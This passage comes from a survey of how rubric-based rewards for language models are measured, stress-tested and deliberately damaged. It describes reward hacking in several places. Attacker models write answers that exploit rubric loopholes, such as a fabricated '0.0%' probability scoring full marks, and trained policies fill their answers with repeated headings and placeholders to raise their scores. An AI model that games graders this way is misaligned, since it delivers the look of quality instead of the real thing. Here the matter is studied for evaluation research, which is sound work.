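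Deciding whether two criteria match also takes judgment, and with thousands of criteria researchers often leave it to software. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped HealthBench criteria by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, and agreement was 95%, but the groups represented broad principles such as not fabricating claims, and specific criteria are harder to match. One rubric might require "about 150 mEq" of sodium bicarbonate and another "a cautious first dose". *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding and auditing rubrics, merges two criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. These two fail that test because a dose of 100 mEq might satisfy only the second. In a list of ten criteria, one disputed match changes coverage by 10 percentage points.

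Expert lists are also expensive. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues use a cheaper check while building rubrics, in which a model breaks the prompt into requirements and marks each one as covered, partly covered or uncovered. This can reveal that a rubric omits a word limit, but it is less likely to find requirements that the prompt only implies. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at checking explicit instructions and much worse at working out the implicit rules that experts prioritize.

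### Judging criteria one at a time

Correctness doesn't require a complete expert list. Experts can read the rubric and accept or reject each criterion. A standard way to combine their votes is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975 for employment tests and similar instruments. If $n$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

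A criterion's content validity ratio is 1 if every panelist considers it essential, 0 if the panel is evenly divided and −1 if nobody does. Four votes out of five give 0.6. This is a stricter test than correctness, since a criterion can be valid without being essential. The ratio also doesn't measure omissions, because the panel votes only on criteria already in the rubric.

Experts may agree that a criterion covers the right topic but disagree about which answers meet it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate. It also cites research on educational assessment in which vague criteria led raters to interpret rubrics inconsistently or rely on an overall impression.

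Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sort such problems into nine failure modes. They derived this list, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Failure mode | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative terms have no objective anchor | The summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
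| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check facts without a reference, source or procedure | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't list them |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements, which prevents consistent partial credit | One item covers clarity, accuracy, completeness and concision |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement of the prompt | The prompt asks for a subject line, but the rubric checks only tone and grammar |
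| Rigid | The criterion is stricter or narrower than the prompt | Code must use one particular library, though others would work |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria score the same behavior | Separate points reward "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackability | Padding or other superficial features can earn top marks | The answer needs ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades the wrong objective or contains a wrong assumption | A haiku must include academic citations |
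| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can make up for failing the main task | A decision memo earns 5 points for its filename and 1 for the right recommendation |

Measuring coverage would reveal the missing subject line, and measuring correctness should reveal the haiku's citations, but both measures can miss several of the other defects. A rubric might match every item on an expert's list and still have criteria that are worded too loosely or weighted wrongly.

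To test whether these defects have measurable effects, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics. Half came from GDPval, which tests professional work products, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks. They applied each failure mode except miscalibrated weighting to half the criteria of every rubric, which produced 480 damaged versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also damaged a quarter and three quarters of the criteria, which added 240 versions for a total of 720.

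They then calculated 17 quality signals for each rubric, including the average content validity ratio, relevance to the task's objectives and redundancy. The panel consisted of five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 rather than human experts. A simple linear classifier, or probe, compared the signals of the 480 half-damaged versions with those of the originals. It identified the right failure mode 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to name the defect directly.

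The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on labeled examples and received the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw only the task and one rubric. Claude could also answer "none", and the test included the 60 clean rubrics, only 18% of which Claude recognized as healthy. The result still shows that the signals contain useful information about what is wrong with a rubric. But someone with a newly written rubric has no clean original to compare it with, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis would then require norms from a larger population of rubrics.

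Their experiment also showed that merging several criteria into one raised the average relevance score, because a compound criterion touches more of the task. Coverage could rise the same way if a matcher counts one broad criterion as a match for several of the expert's. Yet merging can make the rubric worse, because graders often credit a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it, as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

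Finally, Aich and colleagues tested the weights of the undamaged expert rubrics by calculating the rank correlation between the criteria's weights and their content validity ratios in each rubric. They could do this for 48 of the 60 rubrics, since in the other 12 every criterion had the same ratio. The average correlation was only 0.195. It was negative in 10 rubrics, which tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less essential.

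Because the panel was simulated, the finding shows only that human weights conflicted with GPT-5.5's opinion, not which was right. In a short list, a few criteria can also be enough to produce a negative correlation. When a rubric has many criteria, even sensible weights may give the main task too little of the score. On average, an answer could fail one criterion that the panel considered essential and keep up to 95% of the score.

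### Preference accuracy

Researchers can also test how the rubric ranks answers instead of examining its criteria. Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the rubric gives the higher score to the answer already known to be better. Someone still has to decide which answer is better, but people can often do this without being able to list all their reasons.

Zhang and colleagues had seven models choose the better answer in pairs that people had already judged. Each model chose without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself and with a human rubric. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the human one. Across the seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own. Having more criteria didn't explain the advantage, since Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two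 human criteria and about 58% with its own full rubrics.

These pairs are harder than average because Zhang and colleagues favored cases that mislead judges, such as pairs in which the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long. This explains how a judge could do worse than chance. The gap between human and model rubrics may be smaller on ordinary pairs.

The judge also affects the result. Even with human rubrics, accuracy reached only about 85%, partly because judges sometimes found that an answer failed a requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. A rubric reward that adds up fixed weights would prevent this mistake, but it would still depend on the grader's verdict for each criterion.

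Tkachenko and colleagues also measure *selective* preference accuracy, which counts only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10, so that small grading errors don't decide a comparison. On the RubricBench pairs, the best of six methods reached 59.8%. Because the measure ignores near-ties, a rubric that often can't separate the answers can still score well.

The four answers from the previous section show why that matters. A good answer met criteria A, B, C and D, and the policy produced ABC, ABD, ABCD and A. In five of the six possible pairs, one answer is better than the other. A rubric that omits D ranks four of these five pairs correctly and ties ABC with ABCD, so its preference accuracy is 80%. Its selective accuracy is 100% because that metric excludes ties. But training on this rubric favors ABC and ABCD, and once the policy produces only those two, the rubric can't rank any pair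 of unequal answers. If the rubric instead inverts D, so that meeting it lowers the score, it ranks three of the original five pairs correctly and none of the unequal pairs that remain after training.

A rubric's preference accuracy therefore depends on which answers it is tested on. Existing datasets usually contain answers from other models, while a policy trained on the rubric produces answers that training has already favored for scoring well on it. Whether rubrics with higher preference accuracy produce better policies has to be tested separately.

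A more demanding test uses answers from models stronger than the rubric writer. Tkachenko and colleagues generated rubrics with GPT-5.1 and used them to rank answers from eight models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then compared each ranking with the ranking from an expert's rubric, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best method averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, ranging from 0.385 on consumer questions to 0.516 on finance and law. Random grading errors account for some of the shortfall, but the generated rubrics probably also measured quality differently from the experts' rubrics.

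This comparison accounts for the weights and doesn't require anyone to match criteria. But it can't detect an omission that both rubrics share, and it doesn't show which criterion caused a disagreement.

### Stress tests

Ordinary answers may never reveal a loophole that a policy could learn to exploit. In a stress test, an attacker model reads the rubric and tries to write a bad answer that scores well. Roy and colleagues include such a test in an audit with four parts:

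- *Structure:* three models vote on whether each criterion tests one behavior, avoids contradictions and is concrete enough to apply.
- *Reliability:* different graders, repeated gradings and paraphrased criteria should produce similar results.
- *Preference fit:* the criteria should apply to the prompts and help a judge predict human preferences.
- *Robustness:* an attacker tries to earn a high score while violating a criterion's purpose, and a separate model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether it succeeded.

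The verified fool rate measures robustness as the share of attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model labels as exploits. The audit covers reusable rubrics, which apply the same criteria to many prompts, so the figures may not apply to rubrics written for a single prompt.

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods on four datasets of human preferences, and no method did best on every measure. Preference accuracy varied little, from 65.0% to 68.7%, but the fool rate, which is how often attackers fooled the grader, ranged from about 30% to 52%. AutoRule and AgentEval both had an accuracy of 68.2%, but their fool rates were 50% and 33%.

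High agreement between graders did not guarantee robustness either. The method with the highest fool rate had the second-highest agreement, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, the lowest fool rate and the highest preference accuracy. However, on one dataset only 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical prompt.

Roy and colleagues also edited their own rubrics in two ways, and each edit mainly improved one measure. Keeping only criteria that tended to favor the human choice raised preference accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, but lowered the fool rate only from 46.4% to 43.2%. Rewriting criteria to close loopholes lowered the fool rate to 36.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 64.9%. The fool rates are uncertain because, when people checked the answers labeled as exploits, a majority agreed with only 72.7% of the labels.

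### Questions with no honest answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests rubrics for single prompts. In each of its 169 tasks, the question calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. The documents might contain too little evidence or conflict with one another, or the question might rest on a false premise. An honest answer has to point out the problem. Each task comes with a certificate that specifies which claims an honest answer may and may not make. The rubric writer sees the question and the documents but not the certificate.

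After the rubric writer finishes, an attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximize its score. A grader scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Another model, called the oracle, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and the oracle finds a violation.

One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they don't support any figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet still gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as though a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. An expert reviewing each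 criterion might have caught this mistake, but the probability requirement would look reasonable to anyone who didn't compare it with the documents.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The exploitation rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Stronger models generally did better, but the differences among models of similar strength were too small to be reliable. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but these rates aren't typical because the tasks were chosen from those that at least two of three reference models had already failed. Chance also affected whether a rubric was exploited. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had both exploited and unexploited rubrics.

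Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the difficult tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In 45 attempts, the attacker never exploited a rubric that followed the certificates. This suggests a good rubric can resist the attacker, but the oracle used the same certificates to judge violations, so the test was easier for these rubrics than for the others.

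A rubric could pass these tests by rewarding every refusal to answer, so the benchmark also includes 48 answerable questions, many of which look like the impossible ones. A useful rubric has to reward a confident answer to the answerable questions.

The exploitation rate varies greatly with the choice of oracle. Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attackers' answers and grader's scores. The rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two oracles flagged all 15 answers that Claude had flagged, but all three relied on the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove the verdicts right. An audit also found that some of the prepared honest answers omitted things their certificates required. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing rubrics under one procedure than for estimating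 how often rubrics fail in general.

An attacker can read the rubric, while a policy in training usually sees only the prompt and has to discover loopholes through the rewards its samples receive. Some loopholes that an attacker finds immediately might therefore never appear in the policy's samples. But the attacker in this test writes only one answer per rubric, while a policy can try thousands and learn from each success.

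## What happens when rubrics are damaged on purpose?

Researchers can test how much a defect matters by deliberately putting it into a rubric, training a policy on the result and comparing it with a policy trained on the intact rubric. Few have done this. Others have removed criteria, or sorted rubrics into good and bad, but measured only how well a judge then chooses between two answers. That takes less compute, but a rubric needs to be better to train a policy than to compare two finished answers, so a defect that has little effect on the judge's choices may still harm a policy.

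### Six versions of the same medical rubrics

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of damage in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 HealthBench conversations, using physician-written rubrics that average 11.5 criteria. They then repeated the training with five damaged versions of the rubrics and tested each trained model on 500 other HealthBench conversations.

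They trained each version in two ways, with ordinary GRPO on rubric rewards and with their own method, RuscaRL, which also shows the policy some of the criteria while it writes its practice answers. Within a group of eight answers, the share of criteria shown ranges from all to none, and these hints fade out early in training. Under RuscaRL, a damaged criterion therefore affects the policy both as an instruction and as part of the reward.

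The untrained model scored 23.4 on the 500 test conversations. The trained policies scored as follows.

| Rubrics | What Zhou and colleagues changed | Ordinary GRPO | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory | Added logically conflicting criteria from GPT-4.1 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Ambiguous | Added vague or subjective criteria from GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half removed | Deleted a random 50% of the criteria | 43.2 | 48.1 |
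| Inverse | Swapped high-point and low-point criteria | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Negated | Flipped the sign of every criterion's points | 4.3 | 8.2 |

With the original rubrics, ordinary GRPO raised the score by 28.6 points. With half the criteria removed, it raised the score by 19.8 points, or 69% of the original gain. Ambiguous rubrics preserved 71% of the gain and contradictory ones 82%. Losing almost a third of the gain matters, but negated rubrics did much more harm, leaving the policy 19.1 points worse than before training.

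The inverse rubrics probably did harm because HealthBench gives negative points for faults, and swapping the highest and lowest values turned these into rewards. If only important and minor criteria had traded weights, the policy should still have gained by satisfying both. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a question about reinforcement learning, where an answer earns 3 points for a step-by-step analysis and 6 for explaining the key elements, and loses 7 for confusing two of them. If the highest and lowest values trade places, the answer loses 7 points for the explanation and earns 6 for the confusion. Negating the rubric has nearly the same effect, since the answer then loses 6 for the explanation and earns 7 for the confusion.

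Contradictory criteria may be fairly harmless because they cancel. Suppose one added criterion rewards recommending an antibiotic and another, with the same weight, rewards not recommending one. Every answer meets exactly one of them, so the pair drops out of GRPO's advantages. An added criterion that contradicts a genuine one cancels it, which has the same effect as omitting the genuine criterion. The ambiguous criteria did more harm under ordinary GRPO. If every answer had met them, they would have changed nothing, so some of them probably separated answers for reasons that had little to do with quality.

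The rubrics with half their criteria removed probably understate the harm of real omissions. Zhou and colleagues deleted criteria at random, so a requirement missing from one rubric, such as asking about other medication, could remain in hundreds of others, and the policy could still learn it from those. When a rubric writer habitually omits a requirement, the other rubrics lack it too, so the policy can't learn it from them.

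RuscaRL scored higher than ordinary GRPO on HealthBench with every version of the rubrics, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is consistently more robust to noise. Its advantage is less clear when measured by how much each method's score fell. Contradictory criteria lowered RuscaRL's score by 7.1 points and ordinary GRPO's by 5.2, perhaps because RuscaRL's hints also gave the policy incompatible instructions. On LLMEval-Med, another test with open-ended medical questions, all three milder kinds of damage lowered RuscaRL's score more than ordinary GRPO's. Removing half the criteria lowered RuscaRL's score by 6.7 points and ordinary GRPO's by 1.7, although RuscaRL started from a higher score (65.3 against 56.5) and stayed ahead.

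Training on damaged rubrics barely changed scores on multiple-choice tests. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, the model scored 61.8 before training and 61.2 after training on negated rubrics. It had evidently learned to write bad answers without losing the knowledge needed to write good ones. Training on the original rubrics raised the score only to 62.3, so a researcher who used only multiple-choice tests might have concluded that rubric quality makes no difference.

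In the same setup, using a weak grader lowered the score more than deleting half of every rubric did. When Zhou and colleagues kept the original rubrics but replaced their usual grader, Qwen3-32B, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RuscaRL's HealthBench score fell from 56.4 to 45.3. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with human experts almost as closely as Qwen3-32B did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the policy trained with it reached only 48.9. With gpt-oss-120b, whose kappa was also 0.74, the policy reached 56.6. Something other than measured agreement with experts can evidently change scores by seven or eight points, so equally large differences between rubric versions call for caution.

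Repeating the training would help to settle this, but it isn't clear that Zhou and colleagues did so. They report means and standard deviations over three runs, and most of the standard deviations are below 1 point. They say in one place that they repeated each experiment with different random seeds, but elsewhere they call the repeats evaluation runs. The untrained model also has a standard deviation, which can only come from repeated evaluation. If they trained each policy once and tested it three times, the small deviations don't show how much a second training run would differ. The collapse under negated and inverse rubrics is too large for this to matter, but the ranking of the three milder kinds of damage is less certain.

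### Leaving out whole categories

Gunjal and colleagues removed criteria by category instead of at random. For this experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 others. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics using reference answers.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 37.2% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
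| No category labels | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the policy's score by 2.3 points. In the medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released, 31% of criteria are essential, so this would leave only two or three per prompt. The policy still scored far above the 23.9% they report for training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric. Most of the rubric's benefit seems to come from a few central criteria.

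Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing them, because a useful pitfall criterion has to anticipate the mistakes a policy will make. If so, this result is weak evidence about how much well-chosen pitfall criteria would help. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score by 1.6 points. However, the paper reports only one score per setting, with no margin of error. The full rubrics scored 37.2% here but 35.9% in another of the paper's comparisons, apparently with the same rubrics and training. If two such runs can differ by 1.3 points, the gain from removing the labels may be chance, and so may the loss from keeping only the essential criteria.

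The grading method may also have softened the effect. If Gunjal and colleagues had the grader give a single overall mark here, as they did in other HealthBench comparisons, it could still penalize an obvious fault that no criterion mentioned, so deleting a criterion did not fully remove its influence on the reward. The grader could not do this if the reward were the sum of separate verdicts on each criterion.

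### Removing criteria afresh at every step

Removing criteria can even help if the removal is temporary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) delete a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. Within a step, they score all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, since comparing answers scored on different criteria would be meaningless. The name comes from neuron dropout, an older technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

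The four answers from the earlier sections (ABC, ABD, ABCD and A) show how dropping a random criterion at each step differs from removing one permanently. If the rubric permanently loses D, ABC ties with ABCD at every step. If each step instead drops one of the four criteria at random, ABC ties with ABCD only when D is dropped, and ABCD leads in the other three cases. Averaged over the four cases, the answers score 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 0.25, the same as under the full rubric.

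Yang and colleagues derive the general result. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which answer $i$ beats the group average, before any normalization, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the difference between its verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the lead that remains, $\tilde{u}_i$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}_i] = (1-f)\,u_i \qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde{u}_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

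Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, so it doesn't change how answers rank on average. It does add noise, most of all to answers whose lead depends on one heavy criterion. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. With $f$ at one half, both keep an average lead of 2. But the lead from the single criterion is either 4 or 0, which gives it a standard deviation of 2, while the broader lead has a standard deviation of 1. The policy should therefore be less reliable at learning a trick that satisfies one criterion than at learning a general improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

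The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics from RubricHub, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on other prompts, from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the test answers.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern that Mahmoud and colleagues found with a weak grader. Its medical score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training grader kept rising to 72%. In science, its score from the stronger grader fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then, the policy filled its science answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

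The table gives the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had set in.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

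Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout would have helped little if each run had been stopped at its best point. The points dropout added came mainly from criteria that require substance. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the stronger grader credited 44.0% of the criteria on responding to the patient's context, up from 31.3% without dropout, while the share of communication criteria it credited rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%.

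Dropout stops helping when too many criteria are dropped. In medicine, dropping between 20% and 50% of the criteria raised the late average by 0.4 to 2.0 points, but dropping 60% lowered it by 0.5. Yang and colleagues think the remaining criteria then no longer cover all aspects of quality.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a shortcut is still rewarded as long as one copy remains. If three criteria express the same requirement and each drops out with probability one half, all three drop out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups, which removes the requirement half the time. They report that this beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points at every model size in both subjects.

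The largest of those differences shows how unreliable a comparison of single runs can be. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with each kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout at 50% scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, and dropping whole groups scored 25.1 and 25.9. The reported 2.8-point advantage for dropping whole groups comes from the second runs, whereas the first runs would give a 1.1-point disadvantage. The second run of ordinary dropout also scored slightly below the run without any dropout, so the 3-point gain in the table was not repeated. None of the medical gains is larger than the 3.1-point gap between the two runs of ordinary dropout. The gains of 5 to 7 points in science are more convincing, as is the fact that none of the twelve dropout runs in the table ended below its baseline.

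These gains can't be compared directly with the 8.8 points that ordinary GRPO lost when Zhou and colleagues permanently deleted half the criteria, because the rubrics differ too much in length. The medical rubrics from RubricHub have about 30 criteria on average, so half of one is still longer than a complete HealthBench rubric. Neither group ran a direct test, which would train one policy with a permanent random half of the criteria and another with a changing half under the same conditions.

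### What a judge can tolerate

Experiments on judges also have mixed results. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that most rubrics in an existing dataset contained at least seven criteria, and suspected that many of the criteria were redundant. To check, they randomly removed one to three criteria from the training examples of a reward model that chooses between two answers, and retrained it each time. Accuracy was 95.65% before any criteria were removed and never changed by more than 0.42 points.

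That supports the claim of redundancy only for a fairly easy task. A judge choosing between two answers needs just one criterion that separates them, and most pairs were evidently easy to separate, since accuracy was 95%. The reward model can also make up for a missing criterion because it reads the answers themselves and learns from the correct choices, but a policy trained on a summed rubric reward can't compensate in this way.

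Rubric quality mattered much more in *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026). Kawabata and Sugawara tested judges based on Qwen3-8B and Tulu3-8B, a model built on Meta's Llama, on hard pairs, in which the worse answer is the more polished one. The base models wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated each rubric from 1 to 5. The table compares the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad rubric (rated 1 or 2).

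| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |

A bad rubric lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for both judges compared with no rubric, and brought Tulu3-8B well below the 50% it would get by guessing. A typical rubric made little difference, so an average over all rubrics would have hidden that some helped and others hurt.

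Kawabata and Sugawara selected these rubrics from ordinary output and didn't damage them deliberately. GPT-5's ratings also depended partly on how well a rubric distinguished the better answer from the worse one. A rubric that favored the wrong answer was therefore more likely to be rated bad, so it is no surprise that a judge who followed it chose wrongly. The experiment shows that judges act on misleading criteria, but not how much harm a rubric would do if someone had rated it without knowing the right choice.

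Their remedy is to teach the judge when to ignore a rubric. They generate 16 rubrics for each training pair and measure how far each one shifts the judge toward or away from the correct answer. The rubric writer then learns to imitate the most helpful rubric, and the judge learns to label rubrics as helpful or misleading. If it labels one misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric. Across four benchmarks, this method averaged 58.3% accuracy with Tulu3-8B and 78.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 52.8% and 75.6% for judges that always used rubrics from their base model. These averages cover three training seeds, so they are more reliable than most of the results on policies.

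### Why deletion costs less than reversal

The small effect in Liu and colleagues' test and the large effect in Kawabata and Sugawara's are compatible, because deleting criteria usually preserves the order of two answers, while misleading criteria can reverse it. Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria. The better answer meets 8 and the worse answer meets 5, including 3 that both meet. Deleting a random half of the criteria leaves the better answer ahead in 78% of the possible cases, tied in 16% and behind in 6%. Negating every criterion always puts the better answer behind.

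Over thousands of prompts, a policy trained on half-deleted rubrics gets a weaker but mostly correct signal. This matches the result of Zhou and colleagues, whose policy kept two thirds of its gain. This reasoning assumes that the criteria are deleted at random. If the 5 criteria that only the better answer meets were deleted, the worse answer would score higher, even though the remaining 7 of the 12 criteria were all valid.

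Real rubrics probably fall between these cases. No competent rubric writer negates every criterion, so the collapse to 4.3 on HealthBench is an extreme result. A rubric with one of ten criteria inverted would be a more realistic test, but none of these studies trained a policy on such a rubric.

### Would other models react the same way?

All the policies in these damage experiments were Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This matters because Qwen models have sometimes improved under rewards that contained no useful information. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate even with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adopts three such rewards from their work. One marks each answer 1 or 0 at random, another rewards only wrong answers,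 and the third rewards answers that match an incorrect answer the model often gives.

Under the simple noise theory, random rewards should give training no direction, and inverted rewards should make the policy worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen's mathematics scores rose anyway. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results like these to contamination, meaning the model had already been exposed to the test material, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that training activates shortcuts to memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that GRPO's clipping rule makes random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices. The paper argues that its own training data is probably not contaminated, because none of the datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math.

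If something similar happens with rubrics, part of the gain from a damaged rubric doesn't come from its remaining criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that training on random scores would have raised Zhou and colleagues' policy from 23.4 to 33.4. The original rubrics would then have contributed 18.6 points and the half-deleted ones 9.8. Deleting half the criteria would therefore have removed 47% of the rubrics' contribution, rather than the 31% suggested by a comparison with the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues didn't include a run with random scores, so the size of this correction is unknown.

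Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the negated and inverse rubrics lowered its HealthBench score far below its starting point. If the model improved whatever the reward, these rubrics should have raised the score too. Open-ended medical questions also give a model less opportunity to recall a memorized solution than a mathematics test does. The content of the rubrics clearly mattered, but it is uncertain how much of the gain from the mildly damaged rubrics came from their content.

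Llama models would make a good comparison because they seem more sensitive to bad rewards. In the flipped-reward experiments described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a lower error rate than Qwen2.5-7B could tolerate. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their intact rubrics, which raised its HealthBench score from 12.5 to 46.0, but they didn't repeat the run with the damaged ones.

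## How much depends on who writes the rubric and what they know?

The quality of a rubric may depend on whether the model writing it knows the facts or has been given the answer, as well as on how strong the model is. Gunjal and colleagues tested both factors by training a separate policy on each writer's rubrics, in the same HealthBench setup where they removed categories of criteria.

| Rubric writer | Saw a reference answer? | HealthBench score |
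|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians | Not applicable | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B | No | 31.1% |

Giving o3-mini a reference answer when it wrote rubrics raised the policy's score by 3.5 points. Among the six rubric writers without a reference, the best and worst were 3.1 points apart, and Qwen-7B did slightly better than the much larger Qwen-32B. A reference answer therefore helped about as much as replacing the worst writer with the best.

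Each score comes from a single run, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The two apparently identical o3-mini runs mentioned earlier scored 35.9% and 37.2%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points. With that much noise, the highest and lowest scores from six equally good rubric writers would differ by about 2.9 points on average, nearly the gap observed. One pair of runs gives only a crude estimate, but the table is clearly weak evidence that GPT-4o writes better rubrics than a 7-billion-parameter model.

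The evidence that a reference answer helps is stronger. Both scores with a reference, 35.9% and 37.2%, are higher than all six scores without one, which average 32.5%. The physicians' rubrics and o3-mini's reference-informed rubrics scored too close together to rank, although the physicians' might have been expected to score higher because they came from the same benchmark as the test criteria.

These results don't rule out that the writer's ability matters. The strongest writer working without a reference was GPT-4o, and the grader may again have made up for some omissions by giving one overall mark. The 14-point gain that Li and colleagues got from newer writers and a new pipeline may be partly due to the writers.

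### Where the reference answer helps

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader a reference answer without a rubric, so we can compare all four combinations of rubric and reference answer.

| | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The reference adds 7.8 points without a rubric but only 3.9 with one, so the two seem to supply some of the same information. Either can tell the grader, GPT-4o-mini, what a good answer contains. (In the top row the grader sees the reference, while in the bottom row only the rubric writer does.)

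Training the policy to imitate expert answers directly gave the lowest score, 20.4%. This fits the earlier finding that HealthBench's expert-written answers don't score highly on its own criteria. An incomplete answer is a poor example to imitate, but a rubric writer can still take facts from it and add requirements that it missed. The instructions for the rubric writer describe the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive".

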